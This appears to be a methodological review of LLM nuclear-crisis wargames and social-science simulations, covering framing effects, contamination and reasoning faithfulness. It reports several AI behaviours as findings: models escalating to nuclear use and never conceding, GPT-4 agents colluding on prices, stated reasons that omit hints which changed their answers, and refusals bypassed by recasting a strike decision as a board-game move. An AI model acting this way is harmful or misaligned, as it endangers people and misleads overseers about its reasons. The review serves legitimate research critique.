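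By this reasoning, one of Payne's strongest results is that Gemini wrote of unpredictability as a strategy in 29 percent of its turns, Claude in 14 percent and GPT-5.2 in none. GPT-5.2 also played Beta in several games, so the profile alone doesn't make a model write this way. But after an accident, GPT-5.2 once wrote that the event "provides a 'madman' window" because Beta might now expect it to escalate unpredictably. One such passage in roughly 280 turns would round down to zero, so "almost never" is safer than "never".

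Gemini's 29 percent might still mean that it takes on the character in the prompt more readily than GPT-5.2 does, rather than that it favours unpredictability in general. Separate figures for Gemini's turns as Alpha and as Beta would help to settle this, but Payne does not report them. One quotation suggests a general preference, since Gemini was apparently playing the cautious Alpha when it wrote, after an accident, that it would "leverage this 'madman' perception" to hold its gains.

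The patterns that all three models share are harder to attribute to the models rather than the prompt. All three used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games, and none made a concession. But every scenario describes the consequences of failure without mentioning anything a leader could gain by conceding.

Payne's last argument is that Cold War cues should have led the models to manage crises carefully, but they sometimes reached all-out nuclear war within four or five turns. However, the prompts contain much more than Cold War cues. The first-strike scenario includes a warning that the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation" and ends with "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations". Gemini chose all-out war on turn 4 of that scenario, which followed the prompt closely even though it departed from how the superpowers behaved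 in 1962.

In another game with the same scenario, Claude began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. It pointed out that confidence in the intelligence was only "moderate with significant gaps", a phrase from Alpha's briefing. Both models relied on supplied text but acted on different sentences. Deleting every phrase repeated from the prompt would hide that difference, so a researcher should also record which parts of the prompt each model used.

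### The deadline and the story

Payne's deadline games also used different stories, so the deadlines alone may not explain GPT-5.2's turn to escalation. The model's results in each scenario show how much the story could matter.

| Scenario | Time limit | Cost of failure in the prompt | GPT-5.2's highest step, range across games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | None | Allies defect | 125–250 |
| Power transition | None | Lasting subordination or decline | 175–450 |
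| Resource race | 15 turns | Loss of all the mineral deposits | 450–725 |
| Standoff | 12 turns | A major strategic defeat | 850–950 |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | Destruction of the political system | 725–1000 |
| First strike | 15 turns | "Certain destruction" | 950–1000 |

GPT-5.2 went much higher in the first-strike crisis than in the resource race, although both have a 15-turn limit, so the story itself seems to have an effect. (Both 1000s in the table were accidents.) The deadline, or the winner-takes-all rule that came with it, probably has one too, because GPT-5.2 also went higher in the resource race than in the open-ended games, even though nothing in the resource race threatens the country's survival. Neither conclusion is firm, because each deadline scenario has only two games.

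The combined change had little effect on the other two models. The average level of Claude's actions rose from 187 in open-ended games to 198 in deadline games, and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180, while GPT-5.2's rose from 78 to 200. A general claim that deadlines make language models more aggressive would not fit two of the three models in the study.

Payne mentions earlier runs of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back despite the alarming text. These runs are the right comparison because the story stays the same, but the paper gives no figures for them. A full test would run all seven scenarios with and without the time limit, much as Chupilkin did with the known end.

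### Rerunning with different wording, order and roles

Before attributing a different result to a changed prompt, a researcher needs to know how much results vary when nothing changes. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, with different countries in the leading role, and asked every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

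When a model answered the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A researcher who ran each of two wordings once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the wording. Every comparison therefore needs repeated runs of both the original prompt and the new one.

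**Paraphrase.** The researcher writes several versions of the prompt with the same facts and rules and runs each one many times. *MEMO* (2026) describes such a test with Kuhn poker, a tiny betting game that is a textbook case in game theory. Five prompts gave the same rules in different styles: a gladiator contest, a technical system, a spiritual journey, a friendly chat and a spy mission. Changing the style reversed the results between some models and reordered the ranking. These styles differ more than ordinary paraphrases do, but the result weakens even differences between models, which are the safest kind of finding from a single prompt. It also suggests that the last term in the sum above can be large.

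Chupilkin's robustness checks leave out one model at a time and adjust for differences between models, but do not vary the prompt's wording. Chupilkin argues, correctly, that it would make no sense to demand identical effects from every possible prompt, but a researcher can still check whether an effect has the same direction under several wordings. If adding a third player raises the rate of war under each of five wordings, the finding holds even if the size of the increase varies.

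Models sometimes favour an option because of its place in a list. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options on every run and recorded which position the model picked. In the escalation scenarios the effect was small, and each of the five positions drew about 17 to 23 percent of answers. In two-option questions about arms control, Llama picked the second option 65 percent of the time, which would have looked like a view on arms control if the order had been fixed.

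Swapping roles can change results more than rewording the prompt does. Jensen and colleagues changed only the country making the decision in each scenario. Across the models, 31 percent of answers for North Korea involved threatening or using nuclear weapons, compared with 10 percent for the United States.

A country's name also brings in content that the prompt never mentions. In a smaller sample of written explanations, 25 percent of the responses for China referred to its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. An echo audit would attribute such a passage to the model, although the researcher triggered it by naming China. Payne's invented states avoid this to some extent, but profiles so close to Kennedy and Khrushchev probably bring in a good deal of history too.

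### Rerunning with neutral stakes and different scoring

To test the stakes, the researcher removes the sentences that recommend a course of action or raise the alarm, and keeps the facts. A neutral version of the first-strike scenario might read:

> Intelligence reports indicate that your opponent is moving nuclear forces.
> The reports do not establish the purpose of the movements.

Jensen and colleagues ran a similar test in the other direction. They added one sentence saying that the country's survival was in danger and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and did not change significantly for the other five models. Alarming sentences can therefore push some models towards nuclear options, but not by enough to explain the near-universal nuclear use in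 Payne's games. But a single multiple-choice question is a much weaker test than a long game, where the effect of an early push can build up over many turns.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter tested how much a short instruction can change the result of a whole game. They used Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, to rerun the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' simulation ten times for each condition. Each action had a score, from −2 for peace talks and similar moves to 60 for nuclear escalation. The original prompt was about 1,800 words long, and each change added fewer than 50 words.

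| Change | Average escalation score | Fall from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38 percent |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48 percent |
| Added summary of research on escalation | Less than 1 point lower | 8 percent |
| Asked to plan how to avoid unintended reactions | 4.61 | 28 percent |
| Asked to think about de-escalation strategies | 2.76 | 57 percent |

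Temperature, a software setting rather than part of the prompt, controls how randomly a model chooses each next word. Halving it reduced escalation more than the planning instruction did. A study that doesn't report its temperature leaves out a setting that can matter as much as the prompt's wording.

The original prompt already asked for private reasoning, and the two instructions at the bottom of the table changed its topic. Elbaum and Panter present these instructions as an easy way for officials to limit a model's escalation. If a prompt asks for thoughts about de-escalation, the transcripts will be full of them, and the model may also behave more peacefully. An analyst would therefore be mistaken to count those thoughts as a sign of a peaceful disposition. The study used one small model that its developers had trained little for safety, so larger models may react less.

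Scoring is part of the framing too. Payne's simulation gives territory to the side that takes the higher step, and it discounts the two highest threats until one side has used a nuclear weapon. A state that wants full credit for threatening cities therefore has a reason to make a smaller nuclear strike first. Each turn, the models see how the territory changed, so they can respond to the scoring. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to this reward for aggression and to the one-way accidents.

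A rerun could let accidents lower the level of escalation as well as raise it, or award territory by conventional strength instead of by the level of escalation. It could also let a side that makes a limited concession keep part of the disputed land. If the models still never conceded, that would be much stronger evidence about the models themselves.

The goal a player is given may matter as much as the points. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a crisis game in which AI players led two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, even after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when Red was given an explicit objective, to settle a border dispute on its own terms.

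They ran each version only a few times, and they point out that their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write any move instead of picking from a menu. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed model, varying whether players get a goal and whether they get a menu. Running all four combinations would show how much each feature matters.

Game designers can also give strategic advice without meaning to. *Age of LLM* (2026) presents a strategy game in which two models compete to destroy each other's base. Its prompt was supposed to contain only rules, but the version that produced the published results also included hints, which were later removed. That version also named two ways of winning, nuclear and military, in its opening sentence and mentioned peace only as a way to force a draw. The paper acknowledges that this ordering may have affected how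 the games ended. The rules also make a missile launch fail without scouting, so any sensible player will scout, and a researcher can't treat scouting as evidence of a model's preference.

Background reading in the prompt can make a model's conclusions look more independent than they are. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay describes giving a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, along with a procedure that made it weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear use in these simulations usually stayed limited, and Keay notes that exercises with human players led to similar conclusions. The essay gives no figures. If the background material included lessons from similar exercises, some of that agreement could come from that material. Running the same simulation without it would show how much.

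### Framing effects that people share

Some changes to a prompt alter the situation it describes, and a careful person would respond to them too, so a change in the result isn't necessarily a distortion. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so an adviser to Pakistan might reasonably recommend a threat that an adviser to India would not. Jensen and colleagues therefore decline to call the differences between countries bias.

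Other changes leave the facts the same but still affect people's choices. People choose differently when the same gamble is described as a gain rather than a loss, and the order of the options in a survey affects their answers. League and Dawson say that wargames give human players a strong, unrealistic bias towards action. If models escalate partly because they are in a wargame, human players might do the same.

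Some effects of the prompt have no obvious human counterpart. Touchent found that several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic board game. A person might also find the board game easier to discuss, but a refusal that disappears when the decision is relabelled looks like a product of safety training. Touchent also found that instructing models to analyse in Japanese cut the rate of nuclear strikes, which may be another effect without a human counterpart.

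Telling the two kinds of effect apart reliably requires human data. A researcher can give the same pairs of wordings to people and to models and compare the size and direction of the shift in each group. If people react to a deadline about as strongly as GPT-5.2 does, a simulation of people may need to reproduce that reaction. If a gladiator theme changes how models bet but not how people bet, the researcher should average over several themes or remove the theme. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave their scenarios to human participants, so this comparison is still missing for nuclear crises of this kind.

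## Finding out whether the model has already read the study or the theory

Chupilkin's agents justified their attacks by backward induction. They may have worked out the argument from the situation, or they may have recognised a textbook problem and given the textbook answer. Comparing their transcripts with the prompt can't show which they did.

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training text includes the study, result or theory that a simulation is meant to test. It is harder to find than an echo, because a researcher can read the whole prompt but usually can't read the training text.

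### Four routes into a simulation

Prior reading affects a simulation most directly when the model recalls a result. If the model has read the study that the simulation is meant to reproduce, its choices can drift towards the published figures, and its stated reasons may not mention the study. When the prompt asks it to answer as a shopkeeper, the model gives a motive that a shopkeeper might have, so a reader sees a plausible reason for a number that came from a journal article.

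A model can also recognise a famous setup without remembering any particular result. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do badly if both betray. A model that identifies the game may make the move that textbooks expect, even if the researcher has changed the details. Its reasoning may contain technical terms that an ordinary participant wouldn't use, or facts about the game that the prompt doesn't state.

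A model's fluency in a theory's vocabulary may not affect its choices. A model that picks a move for some other reason can still describe it in terms of credibility and resolve, because that is how people write about crises. This mismatch is most damaging to studies that count themes in the text.

Finally, the model's training data may cover events after the date being simulated. A model playing a company director in autumn 2019 may have been trained on text about the pandemic that followed. Its choices will then reflect information the director could not have had, and its reasons may mention the pandemic outright. The problem is harder to detect when the reasons only dwell on supply chains and remote working.

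### Why a model that writes like Schelling is weak evidence for Schelling

Payne writes that some of Gemini's passages "could come straight from the pages" of Schelling's book *Arms and Influence*. Payne found explicit reasoning about commitment in 85 percent of Claude's games, 71 percent of Gemini's and 62 percent of GPT-5.2's, and concludes that the tournament strongly supports Schelling's account of commitment. But Payne grants that the models' abilities probably come partly from the strategic literature in their training.

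Evidence supports a theory only to the extent that it would be less likely if the theory were false:

> odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the theory is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

Suppose a model trained on Schelling's books has a 95 percent chance of writing about credibility in a nuclear crisis if he was right about how states bargain. If he was wrong, the chance might still be 94 percent, because the books are in the training text either way. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so a reader who began at even odds that Schelling was right barely moves after seeing such a passage. Thousands of these passages don't help, because they all draw on the same training text.

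The players' actions are a better test than their writing. In Payne's tournament, opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 27 percent of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The models wrote fluently about deterrence, but a model acting out the textbook would probably have backed down more often, so reading is a poor explanation for this result. The scoring, which rewards the side on the higher step, explains it better.

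Payne had already faced the memorisation objection in an earlier paper with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). They ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and argued that the models were reasoning, partly because many of the situations were new and partly because each model had its own style. The differences in style do show that the models weren't all reciting one text, but differences in training mixture and tuning could also produce them. Facing a new opponent also doesn't make the game new to a model, because the literature on the repeated prisoner's dilemma is largely about how to play against unknown opponents.

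### The dispute over naming games

Researchers have debated this question most fully over the naming game, a standard model of how a group comes to share a convention, such as a word for a new object. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, later published in *Science Advances*, had 24 copies of one model play it. The software repeatedly paired agents at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five rounds, and the prompt described one partner and never mentioned a group.

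With three of the four models tested, everyone in the group was using the same letter within about 15 rounds. Llama 2 took longer. When there were only two letters, Q and M, single agents showed no preference at the start, but groups tended to settle on one letter more than the other. When the researchers added agents who always used the rival letter, a large enough minority of them could overturn a settled convention.

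Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. First, the simulation's code cuts an agent's list down to the matched word after a success, which makes later matches on that word more likely. The more serious objection is that the models may already know how such games end. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge. Most models identified the setup as a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful move. Fewer, though still many, predicted convergence. GPT-4.1 answered that play would almost always settle on a single action, although it didn't identify the setup as the naming game.

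Agents that form a convention as people do would produce the same data as agents that reproduce what they have read about people, which is what "observationally equivalent" means in the title of Barrie and Törnberg's paper. They doubt that disguising the game would help, and suggest inventing one that no model could have seen. They concede that this requires a new theory of human behaviour worth testing. They also note that prior knowledge is a problem with human participants too. Economics students, for example, are more likely to reach equilibrium outcomes in coordination games.

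In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues defend the pruning rule as a standard part of the naming game. They say the rule explains how two agents come to agree, but that pairs agreeing on different letters hinder general agreement. On leakage, they point out that the game is symmetric, so an agent could not learn from the literature which letter will win. They also asked models whether the game involved one other player or a population. Every model answered one player every time, whereas most research on naming games concerns populations. The models advised locking in the first success, which would block consensus if every pair did it.

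Flint Ashery and colleagues add that a model following the textbook advice to keep a winning convention would have ignored the planted minorities. Some groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned a settled letter even without planted agents. A model can recognise a game without using what it has learned about it. They accept that leakage can spoil other experiments, such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. When they informally asked models about this game in early 2024, most attributed their choices to existing research.

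Published data on one model, Llama 3.1, support the reply. After a first-round match, an agent repeated its letter 99.4 percent of the time, and after a first-round mismatch, it switched 97.3 percent of the time. This rule alone doesn't produce consensus, because when a Q-player meets an M-player and both switch, the group has as many Q-players as before. Agreement has to come from how the agents weigh several remembered rounds, which the advice to repeat a success doesn't cover.

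The argument from planted minorities is weaker. Planted agents never switch, so they can win over any agent that tends to copy its partner after a mismatch. The experiment rules out a fixed script, but a model could still have learned this tendency from reading about coordination games.

The size of the minority needed to tip the group is better evidence. Experiments with people put this tipping point at about 25 percent of the group, and theoretical models put it between 10 and 40 percent. The language models' tipping points ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. Agents reciting the literature should have landed near the published figures, so the mismatch makes recall unlikely. It is also hard to reconcile with the reply's description of the tipping points as matching human experiments and theory.

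The two sides are partly answering different questions. Flint Ashery and colleagues say they don't treat models as stand-ins for human participants, and their finding about groups of models survives the objection. Barrie and Törnberg ask what would show that models organise themselves as people do, and convergence alone can't show that. The prompt also asked every agent to give a reason after its letter, but neither side uses those reasons in its argument. Searching them for phrases such as "coordination game" would show whether the agents brought up the theory unprompted during play.

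### Knowledge of the future

Economists call the fourth route *lookahead bias*, meaning that a forecast uses information from after the date it was made for. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) cites a case from Sarkar and Vafa, who gave records of companies' calls with investors from September to November 2019 to Llama 2 and asked it to predict risks. It mentioned Covid-19 in more than 25 percent of cases, although nobody on those calls could have heard of the disease.

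In this case the text revealed the leak, which a number alone would not have done. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a model for specific past values of economic and financial variables. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that the model often reproduced values from before its cutoff almost exactly. Masking identifying details didn't prevent this, nor did telling the model to respect the historical date. The paper therefore proposes measuring the bias instead of trying to remove it.

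Ludwig and colleagues looked for the same problem in 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. From a bill's description alone, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether it passed the House 91.2 percent of the time and whether it passed the Senate 92.5 percent of the time. But only 7.4 percent of the bills passed the House and 6.0 percent the Senate, so always answering "no" would have been more accurate, at 92.6 and 94.0 percent.

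In their other, more telling test, they gave GPT-4o the first half of each description and asked it to complete the text. It reproduced 344 descriptions word for word, and still reproduced 330 when they told it to ignore everything after the bill's introduction. With 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, the same kind of instruction raised the number of exact matches from 60 to 73. So a researcher who tells a model that it is October 1962 and that it doesn't know how the crisis ends should not assume that the model will act without that knowledge.

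Ludwig and colleagues state precisely what a valid test of prediction needs, in a condition they call *no training leakage*. In words, the fact that a researcher chose a case must tell us nothing about whether the model trained on it, or at least nothing related to how well the model does. Written out, with simplified notation:

> E[ Σ D(r) × ( q(t | chosen) / q(t) − 1 ) × loss(r) ] = 0

The sum runs over all the cases *r* that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. D(r) is 1 if the researcher chose the case and 0 otherwise, and *t* indicates whether the case was in the training text. The term q(t) is the probability of that training status, and q(t | chosen) is that probability given that the researcher chose the case. The loss is the size of the model's error, and E is the expected value.

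Suppose that half the experiments in a field were in the training text, and that the model's average error is 1 on those and 3 on the rest, so its true average error is 2. A researcher who favours well-known experiments picks a sample in which 80 percent were in the training text, and measures an average error of 1.4. The fraction in the formula is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for experiments in the training text and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the others. Averaged over the field, the expression is 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.6) × 3 = −0.6, which is the measured error minus the true error, 1.4 − 2.

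A researcher can meet the condition by using only documents published after the model's files, or confidential documents that never became public. Drawing cases at random from a complete collection also works, because the draw can't depend on what the model has read, but the result holds only for that collection. A random sample of published experiments shows how well the model predicts published experiments, including the ones it has read, but shows little about how well it would predict an experiment run next year. The condition also applies when a researcher reports that a simulation "reproduced" a known finding, since that is a prediction of a result already in print.

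### Asking the model and disguising the study

Barrie and Törnberg used the weakest test, which is to show the model the materials and ask what they resemble. It takes little effort, and it is a clear warning sign if the model names the study and its result. But recognizing a study doesn't prove that the knowledge affected how the model played, and a model that can't name a study may still draw on it. The question also encourages the model to say yes, so a researcher should ask it about an invented setup as well.

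A model's predictions about an experiment also do not always match what its agents do in one. *Automated Social Science* (2024) described simulated experiments to a language model and asked it to predict the results. The predicted effects were on average 13.2 times larger than those in the simulations. Ludwig and colleagues used a stricter version of the test, in which they gave the model half a document and asked it to complete the rest, but this detects only texts that the model has memorised exactly.

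Disguising the material is a somewhat stronger test. The researcher changes the story, names and labels but keeps the structure. If the choices change, they depended on surface details, though the cause could be the appeal of the new story rather than the loss of the old one. If the choices stay the same, the model may be reasoning from the structure, or it may have recognized the original despite the changes.

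### Changing the payoffs

It is more informative to change the payoffs so that the textbook answer becomes wrong. Here is how this would work for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, which textbooks often score as 3 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a defector against 0 for a cooperator. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. A disguised prompt might begin:

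> You run a radio station. A station in the next valley uses the same frequency.
> Tonight you each choose setting K or setting P, without seeing the other's choice.

K stands for cooperation and P for defection. To hide the familiar payoffs, the researcher multiplies each by 7 and adds 4, which leaves the game strategically unchanged. The researcher then changes two of the four payoffs to make the altered game.

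| Your setting | Other station's setting | Your points, disguised game | Your points, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | K | 25 | 25 |
| K | P | 4 | 15 |
| P | K | 39 | 18 |
| P | P | 11 | 11 |

In the disguised game, P is always better (39 against 25, and 11 against 4). In the altered game, K is always better (25 against 18, and 15 against 11). The researcher tests each set of points with both the radio story and the usual story of two arrested suspects, running each of the four combinations many times.

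A model that works from the points will choose P in the disguised game and K in the altered one, whichever story it gets. A model that follows what it has read may keep defecting whenever the prompt mentions suspects, even when this earns it fewer points. Its reasons are useful here because a researcher can check them against the points. For example, "Defecting is better whatever the other player does" is correct for the first set of points but wrong for the second.

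The test can give misleading results. A model with a trained habit of cooperating will choose K in every version, so it will appear to have calculated correctly in the altered game. The researcher can detect this by swapping the 25 and the 11 in the disguised game, so that K leaves both stations worse off. A model may also fail the altered game because unfamiliar versions are harder for it. Ludwig and colleagues mention a model that could reliably calculate (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)x + 31. A model that passes may have recognised a different textbook game, since game theorists have catalogued all the simple two-player ones.

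The same method suits Chupilkin's game. If mutual peace ranked above attacking a passive opponent, players would no longer have to attack in the last period, and the backward induction argument would fail at its first step. Agents that still attacked and cited backward induction would be reciting a memorized argument.

### Using results from after the training cutoff

A model can't recall a result that didn't exist when its training ended. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature*. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 experimental effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond to each version of the materials, then calculated the predicted effects by comparing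 the simulated answers across versions.

The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. Hewitt and colleagues' page *AI Forecasting* reports a correlation of 0.85 for a 2024 version of the study with slightly different counts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in step with the real effects. To test for contamination, the researchers looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted publicly by GPT-4's cutoff. The correlations stayed high, so recall of results can't explain the model's success.

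However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes. Its correlations were also lower across 606 effects in a second collection of 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once. They were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the 2024 version had low correlations for field experiments and for differences between demographic groups.

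Such a test detects only knowledge of the result. GPT-4's training data included the theories behind many of these experiments, and presumably many similar studies, and the model could generalise from them. This is useful for forecasting, but it means that a correct prediction doesn't show that the theory arose independently in the simulation. The researcher should also check when the study's plan became public, since a preregistration often states the expected result.

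Ludwig and colleagues warn that companies don't disclose what their commercial models were trained on and may keep tuning a model after release, and that other researchers have questioned the stated cutoffs. Researchers can also leak material themselves by entering it into a commercial model. Ludwig and colleagues cite an estimate that 263 benchmarks may have reached OpenAI through people using its services. An open-weight model whose files were published before the study's results is safer, provided it can't search the web. Running the simulation before the outcome exists is safer still. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) describes doing this with economic figures, by asking models for estimates before the official release. A social scientist could likewise archive the simulated answers before surveying people.

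### Training on dated or filtered text

The strongest test is to control what text the model is trained on. Ludwig and colleagues point to models built on time-stamped text, which let a researcher choose the date at which the model's knowledge stops. This can keep a theory itself out of the training data, which testing the model on a result published after its training can't do. Text from before 1960, for example, wouldn't have included Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* or *Arms and Influence*. If a model trained only on that text played a leader in a nuclear crisis and worked out that seeming reckless can be an advantage, that would be much better evidence than anything GPT-5.2 or Gemini could write on the subject.

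Even then, the researcher would have to remove the journal articles Schelling published in the 1950s, and other strategists of the time had related ideas. Filters that search for names and titles miss paraphrases. Web pages and new editions of old books can have early dates but contain later additions. Examples written today to teach the model to follow instructions can also reintroduce modern knowledge. A model trained on less text is also likely to play worse, so it might fail to find the idea because of its limited ability.

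### "Nowhere in its training data"

In Payne's study, Claude often threatened to destroy cities but never chose all-out nuclear war. Payne writes that the distinction between threatening strategic war and waging it "appears nowhere in its training data as an explicit rule", and that this suggests it "emerged from Claude's own strategic reasoning".

No outsider can check this, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's training text, and it is unlikely to be true in any sense that matters. The difference between threatening force and using it is central to writing on deterrence, and Payne says elsewhere in the study that the training data include extensive Cold War strategic literature. The qualification "as an explicit rule" makes the claim easier to defend, but the claim then no longer supports the conclusion, because models learn a great deal that no text states as a rule, including most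 of what they know about grammar and tone.

The prompt contains a simpler explanation. Its escalation ladder lists "Strategic Nuclear Threat" and "Strategic Nuclear War" as separate options, so Claude didn't need to invent the distinction. It only had to prefer one to the other, and its tuning could account for that. Payne explains GPT-5.2's restraint in this way, and calls Claude's ceiling "learned rather than architectural" in the main text. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war either, so Claude wasn't the only model to stop short of it.

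A researcher could test the claim with a model whose developer publishes the training text, such as OLMo, by searching that text for the distinction. With Claude, a researcher can only vary the ladder, for example by merging the threat with the attack or removing the threat. If Claude then stopped at the next step down and gave a similar reason, the ceiling would not depend on the ladder's wording. The researcher still wouldn't know whether Claude reasoned its way to that ceiling or learned it in training.

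## Testing whether the stated reasons led to the choice

Suppose a pricing agent writes "Matching B's cut would start a price war" and leaves its price at 2.10. It may have held the price because it expected a price war. Or it may tend to repeat the last number in the table, and would have held the price whatever it wrote. Nobody can tell these two cases apart by reading the transcript, because the sentence is the same in both.

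*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a transcript reflects what produced the model's choice. To test it, a researcher has to change the prompt or the reasoning and run the model again. Psychologists faced the same problem with people, and some of what they learned applies to models.

### What people can report about their choices

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gathered the evidence against self-report in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when they explained their choice, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly all denied that it mattered.

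Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a choice often don't introspect. They name whatever would normally lead someone to make that choice, for example to prefer one pair of stockings. Part of the evidence was that outsiders given only a description of an experiment tended to name the same causes as its participants. On this view, a report is correct only when the real cause happens to be the obvious one.

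A researcher can run the outsider test on a model by giving a fresh copy of it the situation and the choice, then asking it to guess why a firm might have made that choice. If the guesses match the agent's own reasons, the agent's account may still be true, but an outsider could have made up all of it.

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can reliably say aloud the thoughts they are attending to while they work on a problem. Doing so may slow them down but doesn't change how they solve it. Reports go wrong when the investigator asks about things the person never attended to, waits until the memory has faded, or asks for an explanation instead of the thoughts. Explaining takes extra mental work, which can change how the person does the task.

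The condition on timing also applies to models, and matters even more for them. A reason written before a choice can affect it. But each call to a model is an independent computation, as Fish and colleagues note, so a model asked "why did you hold your price?" in a new call has no memory of the decision and reads its earlier answer much as a stranger would.

Asking a model in advance how it will behave is no more reliable. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller to collude with others, and it replied "No, I won't help you collude". Their GPT-4 agents had already settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to.

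The warning about explanations also applies to language models, which is a problem for simulations because most elicited rationales are explanations. Reasoning tokens are closer to thinking aloud, since models produce them without being asked for a justification.

The condition on attention has no clear counterpart in language models. Ericsson and Simon held that people can report only the few thoughts in short-term memory. Most of the computation behind each word a model writes never becomes text, and the part that does may not be the part that led to its choice.

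### Planting a cue

The stocking experiment works because the experimenters knew about an influence that the shoppers didn't mention. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues applied this idea to language models by reordering the options in a prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

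Later studies mostly plant a hint instead. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint in the prompt that points to a particular option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Have another model read those transcripts and judge whether they mention the hint. A keyword search can mislead here, because a transcript can contain the words without the hint having played any part in the reasoning.

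The score is the share of the remaining transcripts that mention the hint, and it is sensitive to the test's setup. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Chen and colleagues (2025) measured 39 percent for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* repeated the test with the same model and got 74.8 percent. To explain the difference, it suggests that its hints were more explicit, that the company serving the model may have updated it, and that its judge accepted a broader range of wording as a mention. A faithfulness percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the hints and the judge's instructions. In both studies, the model often left out a hint that had changed its answer.

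It also matters whether the researcher reads the model's reasoning tokens or its visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had changed the answer of one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4 percent of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning tokens but not in its visible answer. That share varied widely with the model and the kind of hint, and exceeded 90 percent for some combinations. In 11.8 percent of all cases the model mentioned the hint in neither text, and in 0.5 percent only in the answer. At most a third of the visible answers therefore mentioned the hint.

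These were quiz questions with planted misdirection, and a crisis game may produce different rates. But visible text is what Payne and Chupilkin analysed.

The procedure needs adjusting for simulations. A quiz answer that changes after a hint has probably changed because of the hint, but Jensen and colleagues found that a model's choices in a simulated crisis also vary from run to run.

Suppose an agent attacks in 30 of 100 runs. The researcher adds a line saying that the country's previous leader attacked in a similar crisis, and the agent now attacks in 50 of 100. If the line never discourages an attack, about 30 of the 50 would have happened without it.

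> share of attacks due to the cue = (rate with cue − rate without) / rate with cue
> (50 − 30) / 50 = 40 percent

Even perfectly faithful transcripts could get a low score on the usual measure. They would score 40 percent if 20 of the 50 attacking transcripts mentioned the previous leader. A researcher running this test on a simulation therefore needs many runs of both prompts, and should compare the rate of mentions with the size of the effect.

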